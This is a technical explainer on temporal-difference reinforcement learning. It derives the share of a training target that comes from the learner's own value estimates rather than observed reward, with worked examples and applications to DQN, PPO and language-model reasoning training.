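# How much of a temporal-difference learner's training signal comes from its own value estimates rather than observed reward

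## What a temporal-difference learner is trained on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, and the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) propose rewards for chess of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state.

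Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods for predicting future reward. A TD learner adjusts its predictions toward targets that combine the reward it has just received with its own prediction for the state it has just reached. That prediction's share of the target can range from none to all, depending on the algorithm, the task and the stage of training.

### Reward, return and value

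An agent that cared only about the next reward would play chess badly, since almost every move earns zero. What matters is the return, the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. Usually each reward counts for less the later it comes, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. An exercise in Sutton and Barto has γ = 0.5 and five rewards, −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the episode (one game, say, or one run through a maze) ends. The return is easiest to find by working backwards. It is 2 at the last step, then 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, then 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and from the start −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. Each return is the next reward plus γ times the return that follows, and TD learning rests on this relation. Discounting also keeps the sum finite on tasks that never end.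 A reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The value of a state is the expected return from it under a given policy. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and would have no meaning without it. Yet the agent chooses actions mainly by value. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, all thirty typically bring a reward of zero, so the agent can't rank them by reward but can rank them by the values of the resulting positions. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate values from experience and keep revising those estimates. By convention, v is the true value and V is the learner's current estimate of it.

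True values obey the same relation as returns, averaged over everything that may happen next. The value of a state equals the average reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and dynamic programming can solve it when all the probabilities and rewards are known. A reinforcement learner usually doesn't know them and, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works only from sampled transitions, each a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Rawat also separates prediction, estimating the return of a fixed policy, from control, finding the best policy. The make-up of a target is easiest to see in prediction, because the policy doesn't change.

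### The one-step target

The simplest TD method, TD(0), changes one estimate per step. When the agent leaves state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′, the method makes this update:

V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, a small fraction. The update moves V(S) towards the target, R + γV(S′). R is the reward observed from the environment, and γV(S′) is the learner's own value estimate for the next state, discounted by one step. Using the learner's own estimate of a later state in the target is called bootstrapping. The term in brackets, the target minus the current estimate, is the TD error.

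Suppose a learner moves from state S to state S′, with V(S) = 0.5, V(S′) = 0.8, R = 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the TD error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the new estimate of V(S) is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. The environment supplied the transition to S′ and a reward of zero, but the increase in V(S) came entirely from the value the learner had already stored for S′.

The update rule in Sutton and Barto's opening example has no reward term. A program learns tic-tac-toe using a table that estimates the probability of winning from each board position. The table holds 1 for boards with three of the program's marks in a row, 0 for lost or drawn boards, and initially 0.5 for all others. After each move that it judged best, the program shifts the earlier position's value a fraction of the way towards the later position's. Game results affect the table only through the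 fixed entries for finished boards. If the opponent's strategy is fixed and the learning rate shrinks properly, the table still converges to the true probabilities of winning under the program's best play.

The general idea goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers-playing program, but Samuel and those who followed him used it only as part of larger systems. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) was the first paper to study the method by itself and gave the first formal results. In Sutton's example, a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and then corrects Monday's forecast toward the actual outcome. A TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's forecast. Sutton conceded that such methods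 were hard to analyse and to trust because they learn from previously learned quantities. He noted that no TD method had yet been proved to converge to the correct predictions, and he proved this for TD(0) with linear predictions, under stated conditions.

### Waiting for the outcome

The conventional learner in that example uses a Monte Carlo return, the discounted sum of the rewards observed up to the end of the episode. This return involves no bootstrapping. The learner can't update until the episode ends, so on a task without episodes it can never update.

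Sutton and Barto compare the two kinds of target using the example of a drive home from work. The "reward" on each leg is the number of minutes it took, undiscounted, and the value of a state is the time still to go. The driver leaves the office expecting to take 30 minutes, but runs into rain and then a slow truck, and takes 43. Their numbers give the following targets.

| State | Predicted minutes to go | Monte Carlo target | One-step target (observed + estimated) |
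|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 30 | 43 | 5 + 35 = 40 |
| Reaching the car | 35 | 38 | 15 + 15 = 30 |
| Leaving the highway | 15 | 23 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Secondary road, behind truck | 10 | 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Home street | 3 | 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The learner's own estimate makes up seven eighths of the first one-step target, half of the third and none of the last. The algorithm and its settings are the same on every row, and only the observed minutes and the learner's estimates differ.

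*Lecture 8*, a set of McGill University course slides, labels the Monte Carlo target "the actual return" and the TD target "an estimate of the return". These labels are fair, but Sutton and Barto point out that both targets are estimates of the true value. The true value is an average over all possible drives, while a Monte Carlo return comes from a single drive, including chance delays such as the truck. The one-step TD target also has sampling error, from its one leg of the drive, plus any error in V(S′). Only the error in V(S′) comes from the learner itself.

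An existing value estimate can be a better training target than the observed outcome. Sutton illustrated this with a board game in which long experience has shown that one position is bad, leading to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves from it into the bad one, and then happens to win. A learner trained on the outcome would rate the new position as good because of one lucky game. A TD learner would use the bad position's record to rate the new position as bad too, which is correct if that record is sound. The example assumes that how the player reached the bad position doesn't affect what happens next. Sutton also gave a counterexample in which the bad position always leads to victory when reached from the new one. In that case, bootstrapping from the bad position's overall record gives the new position too low a value.

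### Between one step and the whole episode

An n-step return adds the next n observed rewards, each discounted for its delay, to one value estimate for the state reached after them. These returns range from the one-step target, when n = 1, to the Monte Carlo return, when n is large enough to reach the end of the episode.

The choice of n affects how quickly a reward changes the estimates of earlier states. Sutton and Barto use a random walk with five states, A to E. Each walk starts at C and moves left or right with equal chance, and the only reward is 1 for stepping off the right-hand end. There is no discounting, and every estimate starts at 0.5. If the first walk goes C, D, E and off the right, a one-step learner changes only its estimate for E. For C and D, the target is a reward of 0 plus the next state's estimate of 0.5, so the TD error is zero. With n = 2 the estimates for D and E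 both rise, and with n = 3 or more all three do. In *A Generalized Bootstrap Target for Value-Learning, Efficiently Combining Value and Feature Predictions*, GX-Chen, Chelu and colleagues (2022) use a chain of 16 states with a single reward at the end. Under TD(0) the reward's effect moved back one state per episode, so the first state's estimate needed about 16 episodes to improve, even with a learning rate of 1.

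A learner can also use the λ-return, which averages all the n-step returns with weights that shrink by a factor of λ (lambda) for each extra step. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo return. As defined, the λ-return depends on the rest of the episode, so GX-Chen and colleagues describe it as computable only after the episode ends.

Eligibility traces avoid the wait. A trace is a fading record of the states the agent has visited. Each new TD error updates all of those states at once, with larger updates for more recent ones. In Sutton's original version, the trace fades by the factor λ at each step, and the learner has to store only the running trace, not the whole history.

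This works because the driver's one-step TD errors add up to the Monte Carlo error. From the highway exit onwards, the TD errors are 5, 3 and 0 minutes. Their sum is 8, the difference between the actual 23 minutes remaining at the exit and the predicted 15. Each estimate in between is added once as part of a target and subtracted once as the estimate being corrected, so it cancels. The identity is exact as long as the estimates do not change during the episode. Sutton used it to show that his procedure with λ = 1, which learns from differences between successive predictions, makes the same total change per episode as learning from the final outcome. An algorithm can therefore compute a TD error at every step without, in effect, bootstrapping, which matters for any attempt to measure bootstrapping.

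### What stays fixed and what is not a guess

During an update, the learner treats the target as a constant. In the general form that GX-Chen and colleagues give, the learner multiplies the error by the gradient of V(S), which is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the present state's estimate. It takes no gradient of the target. With a table this makes no difference, since each state has its own entry. In a neural network, the same parameters produce both V(S) and V(S′), so a change meant to adjust V(S) usually shifts V(S′) and therefore the target. The method is called semi-gradient TD(0) because the update ignores this shift. The name appears in course material from McGill University (2022).

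The target is a fixed number at the moment of the update, so one can split it into a reward part and an estimate part without considering how the update would change the estimate. The split holds only for that update, because V(S′) may have changed by the agent's next visit.

A terminal state, the state in which an episode ends, is the only state whose value the learner doesn't have to estimate. Its value is zero by definition, because no reward follows it. Sutton and Barto's pseudocode for TD(0) sets this value to zero and allows any initial value for the other states. The last update of an episode therefore has a target made entirely of observed reward, as on the home street, where the target was 3 + 0. The same is true of any n-step return that reaches the end of the episode. Its missing terms are known to be zero, so counting them as bootstrapping would overstate how much of the target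 comes from the learner's own estimates. A final reward of zero is also informative, because it can change an estimate. When a random walk steps off the left end, the target for A is 0 + 0, and a one-step learner with α = 0.1 lowers its estimate from 0.5 to 0.45.

### Three questions in one

The share of the training signal that comes from the learner's own estimates can be understood in at least three ways, and no standard index appears to cover them all. The first is how much weight the algorithm's settings give to value estimates in the target before any reward arrives. The second is how much of the target's actual size comes from reward on a given task. The third is where the estimates in the target came from, since a stored value may itself derive from earlier rewards.

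In the random walk, the share of the target that comes from reward depends on how it is measured. With α = 0.1, the estimate for E is 0.55 after the first walk. On the next walk that steps from D to E, the target for D is the reward of 0 plus this estimate. The learner's settings give the reward and the estimate a weight of 1 each, as on every step that does not end a walk. Measured by size, the whole target comes from the estimate. However, 0.10 of that estimate came from the reward at the end of the first walk, and the other 0.45 is left over from the initial guess. Over many more walks, the initial guess's contribution shrinks towards zero, while the reward in D's own target remains zero.

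## Computing the bootstrapped weight from the step count, λ and the discount factor

A target is a weighted sum of observed rewards and value estimates, and the algorithm's settings fix the weights before training begins. The bootstrapped weight, b, is the sum of the weights on the value estimates. In the one-step target R + γV(S′), the only value estimate has weight γ, so b = γ.

*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) describes the degree of bootstrapping in words, based on the step count. The bootstrapped weight b also depends on the discount factor γ. For a one-step target, b is 0.99 when γ is 0.99 but 0.5 when γ is 0.5.

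### Deriving the weight

In an n-step return, the first reward has weight 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on up to the nth. The value estimate that closes the sum comes after n steps of delay and has weight γⁿ. It is the only estimate in the target, so

b = γⁿ

Each additional observed step multiplies b by γ. When γ is 0.99, b declines slowly, from 0.990 at one step to 0.980 at two and 0.970 at three.

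The λ-return averages n-step returns of every length, giving the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. The value estimate for the state n steps ahead appears only in the n-step return, where its weight is γⁿ, so its weight in the average is (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹γⁿ.

The reward that comes k steps after the first is part of every n-step return with n greater than k, and the weights of those returns add up to λᵏ. Multiplying by the discount γᵏ gives the reward a weight of (γλ)ᵏ in the average.

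Adding up the weights on the estimates gives a geometric series:

b = γ(1 − λ)[1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …] = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ)

The weights on the rewards sum to 1/(1 − γλ). The formula gives b = γ when λ = 0, the one-step case, and b = 0 when λ = 1, as it should for a Monte Carlo return.

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the rewards have weights 1, 0.72, 0.518 and so on, which sum to 3.57. The value estimates have weights 0.18, 0.130, 0.093 and so on, which sum to b = 0.643. The two sums don't add up to 1 because a value estimate represents all the future rewards from a state, while a reward comes from a single step.

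The same method works for any weighted average of n-step returns. If the n-step return has weight cₙ, then b is the sum of cₙγⁿ over all n. Daley, White and Machado (2024), in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, use this sum to design targets that take less computation. One such target gives weight 0.594 to the one-step return and 0.406 to the six-step return. At γ = 0.99, its b is 0.970, the same as for a three-step return.

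### What b measures

In one simple case, the bootstrapped weight b equals the fraction of the target that comes from value estimates, but in general the two can differ.

Suppose that a task never ends, that every step gives the same reward r, and that the learner's estimates are correct. The value of every state and the target then both equal r/(1 − γ), and the estimates contribute a fraction b of the target. In the example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, a reward of 1 per step gives every state a value of 10. The rewards in the target contribute 3.57 and the estimates contribute 6.43.

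This result holds for any average of n-step returns. Proofs by Daley, White and Machado include the identity behind it, that the weights on the rewards add up to (1 − b)/(1 − γ), where b is the bootstrapped weight. If rewards vary at random around the same mean in every state, the fraction holds for the expected target.

The number b also limits how much error the value estimates can add to the average target, whatever the rewards are. If every estimate is wrong by at most ε, the average target is wrong by at most bε, because the estimates have a total weight of b and the rewards carry none of this error. If every estimate is too high by ε, the average target is too high by exactly bε.

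The update operator takes the current estimates for all states and returns the average target for each state. Each application shrinks the largest error to at most b times its previous size. Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction and b its contraction modulus. Daley and colleagues derive γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) as the modulus for the λ-return. If b is below 1, applying the operator repeatedly brings the estimates to the true values from any starting point.

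The formula appears in control as well as prediction. *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses an algorithm that learns action values from λ-returns while the agent follows a different policy from the one it is evaluating. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimates converge at a rate set by the same expression. Raising λ speeds up this convergence, but it arguably also moves the point of convergence further from the optimal values, so a low b doesn't guarantee accurate values when the data come from a different policy.

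A real learner reduces its errors much more slowly than a factor of b per update, because it moves each estimate only part of the way to a sampled target. With learning rate α, even a learner that updated every state using the average target would only reduce the largest error to 1 − α(1 − b) times its previous size, which is 0.999 for α = 0.1 and b = 0.99. Q-learning, a one-step method for learning action values, updates one state–action pair per sample. In Chen and Maguluri's analysis, which assumes independent samples, the contraction factor of its average update is 1 − D(1 − γ), where D is the fraction of samples that go to the least-visited pair. With 100 equally visited pairs and γ = 0.99, this is 0.9999.

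Learning speed also depends on sampling noise. Daley and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared error for learners whose estimates are linear in the state's features. The bound has 1 − b in its denominator, which favours a low b, but it also has the target's variance in its numerator, and longer returns usually vary more. So b measures how strongly the target depends on the learner's estimates and how fast errors could shrink without noise, but it doesn't predict learning speed.

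### How the settings trade off

Many deep reinforcement learning systems, which store their estimates in neural networks, use a discount factor of 0.99. The table below shows the bootstrapped weights of common targets at that value. The last column shows how many noiseless full updates of every state are guaranteed to halve the largest error.

| Target at γ = 0.99 | b | Sum of weights on rewards | Full updates to halve the error |
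|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.990 | 1.0 | 69 |
| n = 5 | 0.951 | 4.9 | 14 |
| n = 20 | 0.818 | 18.2 | 4 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.832 | 16.8 | 4 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.497 | 50.3 | 1 |
| λ = 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

At λ = 0.95, estimates still have a weight b of 0.83, even though λ is close to the Monte Carlo value of 1. Most of the drop in b happens in the last few hundredths before λ = 1. The weight falls from 0.91 at λ = 0.90 to 0.83 at 0.95, 0.50 at 0.99 and 0.09 at 0.999.

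The discount factor has as much influence as λ. With λ held at 0.95, b is 0.31 when γ is 0.9, 0.83 when γ is 0.99, and 0.98 when γ is 0.999. Dividing b by 1 − b shows why:

b/(1 − b) = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)

For γ close to 1, this ratio is roughly the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), divided by the average length of the returns in the λ-return, 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.95, the average length is 20 steps. The discount horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999, rewards matter over about 1,000 steps, but the learner uses observed rewards from only about 20, so nearly everything else must come from its own estimates. Raising γ to make an agent more far-sighted without changing λ therefore also makes it rely more on those estimates.

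Setting b to one half gives the λ at which rewards and estimates contribute equally under constant reward:

λ = (2γ − 1)/γ

Rewards and value estimates each carry half the weight when λ = 2 − 1/γ, which is 0.889 for γ = 0.9, 0.9899 for γ = 0.99 and 0.9990 for γ = 0.999. With n-step returns, an equal split takes about 7, 69 and 693 observed steps for the same values of γ. When γ is below 0.5, the formula gives a negative λ because rewards supply more than half of even a one-step target.

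According to Daley and colleagues, a λ-return has the same bootstrapped weight b as an n-step return when λ = (1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γⁿ). At γ = 0.99, five steps correspond to λ = 0.804, ten steps to 0.905 and twenty to 0.955, while λ = 0.95 corresponds to about 18 steps.

Targets with the same b can still behave differently. An n-step return puts all of b on the estimate for one state, while a λ-return spreads it over many. Daley and colleagues prove that, under their model of how TD errors vary, the λ-return has lower variance than the n-step return unless the TD errors are perfectly correlated. They tested pairs with matching b on an undiscounted random walk with 19 states, using 100 trials of ten episodes each. With small learning rates, the paired learners improved at almost the same pace. With large ones, the n-step learners' error rose sharply and the λ-return learners did better.

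That experiment had to match the returns by average length because, without discounting, every b is the same. When γ = 1 and the task never ends, b = 1 for every finite n and every λ below 1. Each n-step return then ends with a value estimate at full weight, however many rewards come before it.

### When the episode ends or the data run out

The formula γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) assumes that there is always another state to estimate, but episodes end, and a terminal state's value is zero by definition. Konidaris, Niekum and Thomas (2011), in *TDγ*, explain that all n-step returns that run past the end of an episode are equal, so the λ-return gives their combined weight to the Monte Carlo return. For a state with m steps left, that weight is λᵐ⁻¹. Slides from a McGill University course, *Eligibility Trace + TD(λ) & Start of Model-based*, show it as a tall bar after a row of shrinking ones.

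Leaving out the terminal state's zero value gives the bootstrapped weight for a state m steps from the end:

b × [1 − (γλ)ᵐ⁻¹]

where b is the value for an endless task. In the last step of an episode this is zero. An average over a whole episode is therefore lower than the endless formula suggests, and the gap is widest when episodes are short.

Konidaris and colleagues propose a different average, the γ-return, which weights each n-step return by the inverse of its variance under a simple model and so needs no λ. With γ = 0.95 and ten steps left in the episode, the γ-return gives the Monte Carlo return a weight of 0.05 and has a bootstrapped weight of 0.81, compared with 0.23 and 0.63 for a λ-return with λ = 0.85.

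Many agents collect a fixed number of steps, called a rollout, and then update. If the episode is still going when the rollout stops, the learner has no more rewards to use and has to close the λ-return with a value estimate. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, work out the total weight on estimates for a λ-return cut off after n steps:

b(n) = γ(1 − λ)[1 − (γλ)ⁿ]/(1 − γλ) + (γλ)ⁿ

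This equals b + (1 − b)(γλ)ⁿ, so cutting the return short raises the bootstrapped weight unless γ is 1. The formula gives γ, the one-step value, when n = 1, and γⁿ when λ = 1. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone derived the formula as a limit on how far a target can move when the value estimates change, and showed that the target reaches this limit when all the estimates move by the same amount in the same direction. In their trained Atari agents, the measured weights on individual estimates matched the theory to about eight decimal places.

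An episode that ends and a rollout that stops can look alike in the data because no further rewards follow either one. But they have opposite effects on b, as these values for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 show.

| Steps left | Episode ends there | Rollout stops there, episode continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.181 | 0.956 |
| 20 | 0.573 | 0.881 |
| 100 | 0.830 | 0.832 |

Treating a time limit as a true ending replaces the value estimate at the cutoff with zero. This lowers the calculated bootstrapped weight b, but gives the learner a wrong target wherever reward would have continued.

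### Eligibility traces and the same weights in reverse

A learner with eligibility traces never computes a λ-return, yet the weights derived above still apply to it. The λ-return minus the current estimate is a sum of TD errors:

δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

where δ₀ is the TD error on leaving the state and δ₁ is the next one. The reasoning is the same as for rewards. The error of an n-step return is the discounted sum of its first n TD errors, and the TD error i steps ahead belongs to every return with n greater than i. The combined weight of those returns is λⁱ.

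At each step, a learner with eligibility traces multiplies all existing traces by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. When a new TD error arrives, a state visited i steps earlier has a trace of (γλ)ⁱ, so the error updates that state with the same weight as in the λ-return. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) proves this equivalence for λ = 1 by writing the total update as a double sum over states and later TD errors, then swapping the order of summation. For smaller λ, the same swap works with γλ in place of γ in the weights.

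In this example, an episode visits states A, B and C once each and then ends, with rewards 0, 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, λ is 0.8, and the current value estimates are 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C. For state A, the one-step return is 0.36, the two-step return is 0.486 and the Monte Carlo return is 0.81. Their weights are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.64, so the λ-return is 0.668, which is 0.468 above A's current estimate.

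In the trace method, the TD errors are 0.16, 0.14 and 0.4, and A's trace at those steps is 1, 0.72 and 0.518. Multiplying each error by A's trace and adding the results gives 0.16 + 0.101 + 0.207 = 0.468, the same change before the learning rate is applied. The bootstrapped weight in A's target is 0.31, even though the trace method looks like a series of one-step updates, each with a weight of 0.9 on the next estimate.

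The match is exact if the estimates stay fixed until the episode ends, as with the TD errors on the drive home. van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues (2015) note in *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* that ordinary TD(λ), which uses these traces to update at every step, comes close to the λ-return updates only when the learning rate is small. A large λ together with a large learning rate can make the estimates diverge, even on simple tasks.

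For example, an agent spends three steps in a single state, receives a reward of 1 each time, and then the episode ends. Both γ and λ are 1, and the initial estimate is 0. The three Monte Carlo returns are 3, 2 and 1. Applying them in turn with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the estimate to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.375. Updating online with traces moves it to 0.5, then 1.5, then 0.75. These settings give b = 0 in both cases, but only the first procedure learns from pure Monte Carlo returns. With a learning rate of 0.1, the final estimates are 0.523 and 0.510, and the difference quickly becomes negligible at smaller rates.

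True online TD(λ), the algorithm that van Seijen and colleagues study, removes the gap with two small changes to the update rules. It produces exactly the estimates a learner would get by redoing its past updates at every step with λ-returns cut off at the current step, like those in the table above. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a state's target has a bootstrapped weight of 0.990 one step after the visit, 0.956 after five steps and 0.881 after twenty. The weight falls as the learner observes more rewards, and when the episode ends, the target no longer needs an estimate at the cut-off.

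### The weight in some actual agents

Deep Q-Network (DQN) learns to play games by training a neural network to estimate the value of each action. It uses the highest action value in the next state as that state's value, computed with an older copy of the network. That value is still the learner's own estimate, so it counts fully towards b. Daley and colleagues trained DQN with three-step and five-step returns on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games.

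Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a separate policy alongside a value network, the critic. Its λ-returns are usually called generalized advantage estimation. An advantage is the λ-return minus the current state's estimate, and subtracting that estimate doesn't change the weights on later ones. Daley and colleagues call λ = 0.95 a common default for PPO. Their own tests on three simulated walking and running robots used γ = 0.99 with λ values of 0.804, 0.905 and 0.955.

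The newer Short-to-Long agent trains four value networks with different discount factors and chooses actions using only the last, which has γ = 0.99. Che and colleagues ran it on 57 Atari games with λ = 0.65 and 32-step rollouts, the same settings as PQN, the Atari agent they compared it with. For simulated dogs and humanoids, they used one-step targets.

| Agent | Task | Target | γ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
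| DQN, one-step form | Games | n = 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| DQN, three-step | MinAtar | n = 3 | 0.99 | 0.970 |
| DQN, five-step | MinAtar | n = 5 | 0.99 | 0.951 |
| PPO, common default λ | Simulated robots | λ = 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.832 |
| PQN and Short-to-Long's acting network | Atari | λ = 0.65, 32-step rollouts | 0.99 | 0.972 to 0.990 |
| Short-to-Long's acting network | Simulated dogs and humanoids | n = 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 |

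The Atari range reflects a state's position within a rollout, with b = 0.972 at the start and 0.990 at the end. The average is 0.974 if no episode ends in between. The PPO figure applies to long stretches of data and rises towards 0.990 in the last few dozen steps of a rollout. For soft actor-critic, one of the two algorithms used for the dogs and humanoids, the target also includes a bonus for acting unpredictably. This bonus is neither observed reward nor a value estimate, and b excludes it.

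All of these agents have a b above 0.8, but the weight left for reward varies considerably. Under constant reward and correct values, PPO's default gets 17% of its target from observed reward, and a one-step learner gets 1%. The other three Short-to-Long networks show the effect of the discount factor alone. On Atari they use the same λ and rollouts, but their discount factors of 0.75, 0.917 and 0.971 give bootstrapped weights of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.92 at the start of a rollout.

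## Correcting the figure for rare and distant rewards

The bootstrapped weight b equals the estimates' fraction of the target when every step gives the same reward, but many tasks give no reward until the end. Suppose a one-step learner with γ = 0.5 plays a game of 100 moves, with a reward of 1 on the last move and zero before it. Its target comes entirely from its value estimates on the first 99 moves and entirely from the reward on the last. Yet b is 0.5 on each of the first 99 moves, which would suggest an even split between reward and estimates.

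Moving rewards within an episode leaves b unchanged, but it can make a task much harder. In *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) tested conventional algorithms that became unstable or very slow, or failed, when all reward came on the last step. The realised share does depend on timing, because it is the part of a target's actual size that comes from value estimates, given the rewards that occurred. The rest comes from observed reward.

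### One reward at the end

Suppose the only reward, R, comes on the last step and the learner's estimates are already correct. A state m steps from the end (m = 1 for the last state before the end) has the value γᵐ⁻¹R. Every n-step return and every λ-return from that state also equals γᵐ⁻¹R, so n and λ affect only how much of the target comes from observed reward and how much from the learner's estimates.

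If m is at most n, the n-step return includes the reward, and the whole target is observed reward. If m is larger than n, the observed rewards are all zero, so the whole target comes from the learner's own estimate. It equals γⁿ times the estimate for a state m − n steps from the end, which is γⁿ × γᵐ⁻ⁿ⁻¹R, or γᵐ⁻¹R again.

In a λ-return, a reward that comes m − 1 steps after the first has a weight of (γλ)ᵐ⁻¹. Dividing its contribution by the size of the target gives

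reward's share = (γλ)ᵐ⁻¹R / γᵐ⁻¹R = λᵐ⁻¹

and the realised share of the estimates is 1 − λᵐ⁻¹. With λ = 0.95, reward supplies the whole target one step from the end, 49% of it at 15 steps, 8% at 50 and 0.6% at 100. If the outcome is uncertain, as in a game that the agent sometimes loses, the formula holds for the average target.

Both R and γ cancel because an estimate further along the path is closer to the reward, which makes it larger than the present state's value by exactly enough to offset its discount. The weight b includes the discount but not this growth in the estimates. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, with 100 steps left, the bootstrapped weight is 0.83 even after allowing for the episode's end, while the realised share is 0.994. When γ is 1, there is no discount to offset, so the two figures agree.

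The discount factor still sets the size of the whole target. A reward of 1 that lies 100 steps away gives a target of 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00003 at γ = 0.9. In both cases, observed reward supplies 0.6% of the target when λ = 0.95. At γ = 0.9, a reward that far away gives the learner almost no signal, either from observed reward or from its own value estimates.

Discounting also determines how far ahead the learner's objective reaches. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between an immediate reward of 10 and a delayed jackpot of 200. At γ = 0.4 the jackpot is worth 5.12, so the agent should take the 10. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.50, so the agent should choose the jackpot. Those values match a jackpot on the fifth step, where observed reward makes up 81% of the target at either discount factor if λ =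 0.95. Changing γ can therefore reverse the best choice without changing how much of the target comes from observed reward.

All of this assumes correct estimates, which a learner has only late in training, if ever. If every estimate starts at zero, the λ-return m steps from the end is (γλ)ᵐ⁻¹R. Reward supplies all of it, but the target is only λᵐ⁻¹ of its correct size. As the estimates improve, they supply the rest, and reward's share falls. In the earlier three-state example with λ = 0.8, reward supplied 78% of state A's target while the estimates were too low. With correct estimates, it would supply 0.8², or 64%. A high reward share early in training can therefore mean that the estimates are still near their starting values.

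### The average over an episode

An episode of T steps passes through one state at each distance from 1 to T. For an n-step return, the n states nearest the end have targets made of reward and the others have none, so reward's average share is n/T, or 1 if n exceeds T. For a λ-return, the average of λᵐ⁻¹ over those states is

(1 − λᵀ)/(T(1 − λ))

The table gives reward's average share when the only reward comes on the last step.

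| Steps in the episode | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 20 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |

In long episodes, λ = 0.95 gives reward the same average share of the training signal as 20 observed steps, because 1/(1 − λ) is 20. Making such an episode ten times as long reduces that share to a tenth of its previous value.

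Reward's share of the target is far below the average at the start of a long episode. With λ = 0.95, reward makes up about 0.6% of the target at the first step of a 100-step episode. At the first step of a 1,000-step episode, it makes up about 6 parts in 10²³, which is less than the rounding error of the double-precision numbers normally used in scientific computing. Whether the agent won or lost therefore makes no difference to the computed target for its opening move. The outcome can affect the value estimate for that move only by first changing the estimates for later states.

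These averages count every state's target equally, which is reasonable if each state gets one update. Dividing the total reward in all the targets by their total size gives a different answer. For T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, reward supplies 17% of the total, because the last 100 states account for 63% of the total and their targets contain more reward. For long episodes, this pooled share approaches 1 − b. So b can be accurate for a whole run of targets but badly wrong for most of them individually, and anyone quoting a share should say how it was averaged.

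The number of successive targets through which a reward must pass matters, as well as the share of the training signal that comes from the learner's own estimates. For the outcome of a 4,096-step episode to affect the value of the first state, it has to pass through 4,096 one-step targets, or 64 targets of 64 steps each. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares one-step and 64-step DQN on a combination-lock task with horizons from 256 to 4,096 steps. The one-step learner had much larger value errors, even though the two learners had similar TD errors. The paper attributes the difference to bias in each target, which accumulates over the horizon.

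### Long answers from language models

Researchers who train language models to reason have published the same calculation. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as a step. Answers can run to thousands of tokens. A checking program scores only the finished answer, so all earlier rewards are zero, and γ is usually 1.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) derived that the final reward decays in the critic's target by a factor of λ raised to the number of remaining steps. *VAPO* (2025), a follow-up also from ByteDance, calculates this factor as about 0.006 for a λ of 0.95 and 100 steps, and describes the resulting value updates as "almost entirely bootstrapped". The default λ of 0.95 came from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way and long returns are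 noisy. Yuan and colleagues argue that there is much less reason to reduce noise in the critic's targets when the only reward is a single score for the finished answer.

*TPPO* (2026) shows that, with γ = 1 and no reward before the end, every TD error except the last is the difference between two of the critic's own estimates. Because λ = 0.95 gives distant TD errors little weight, the early tokens of a long answer receive a signal made up almost wholly of changes in the critic's predictions over nearby tokens.

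Yuan and colleagues responded by using two values of λ. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so they consist entirely of observed reward. The λ-return that trains the policy keeps λ = 0.95 and remains mostly bootstrapped on long answers. Because the bootstrapped share differs between the critic and the policy, a single figure for this kind of agent would be misleading.

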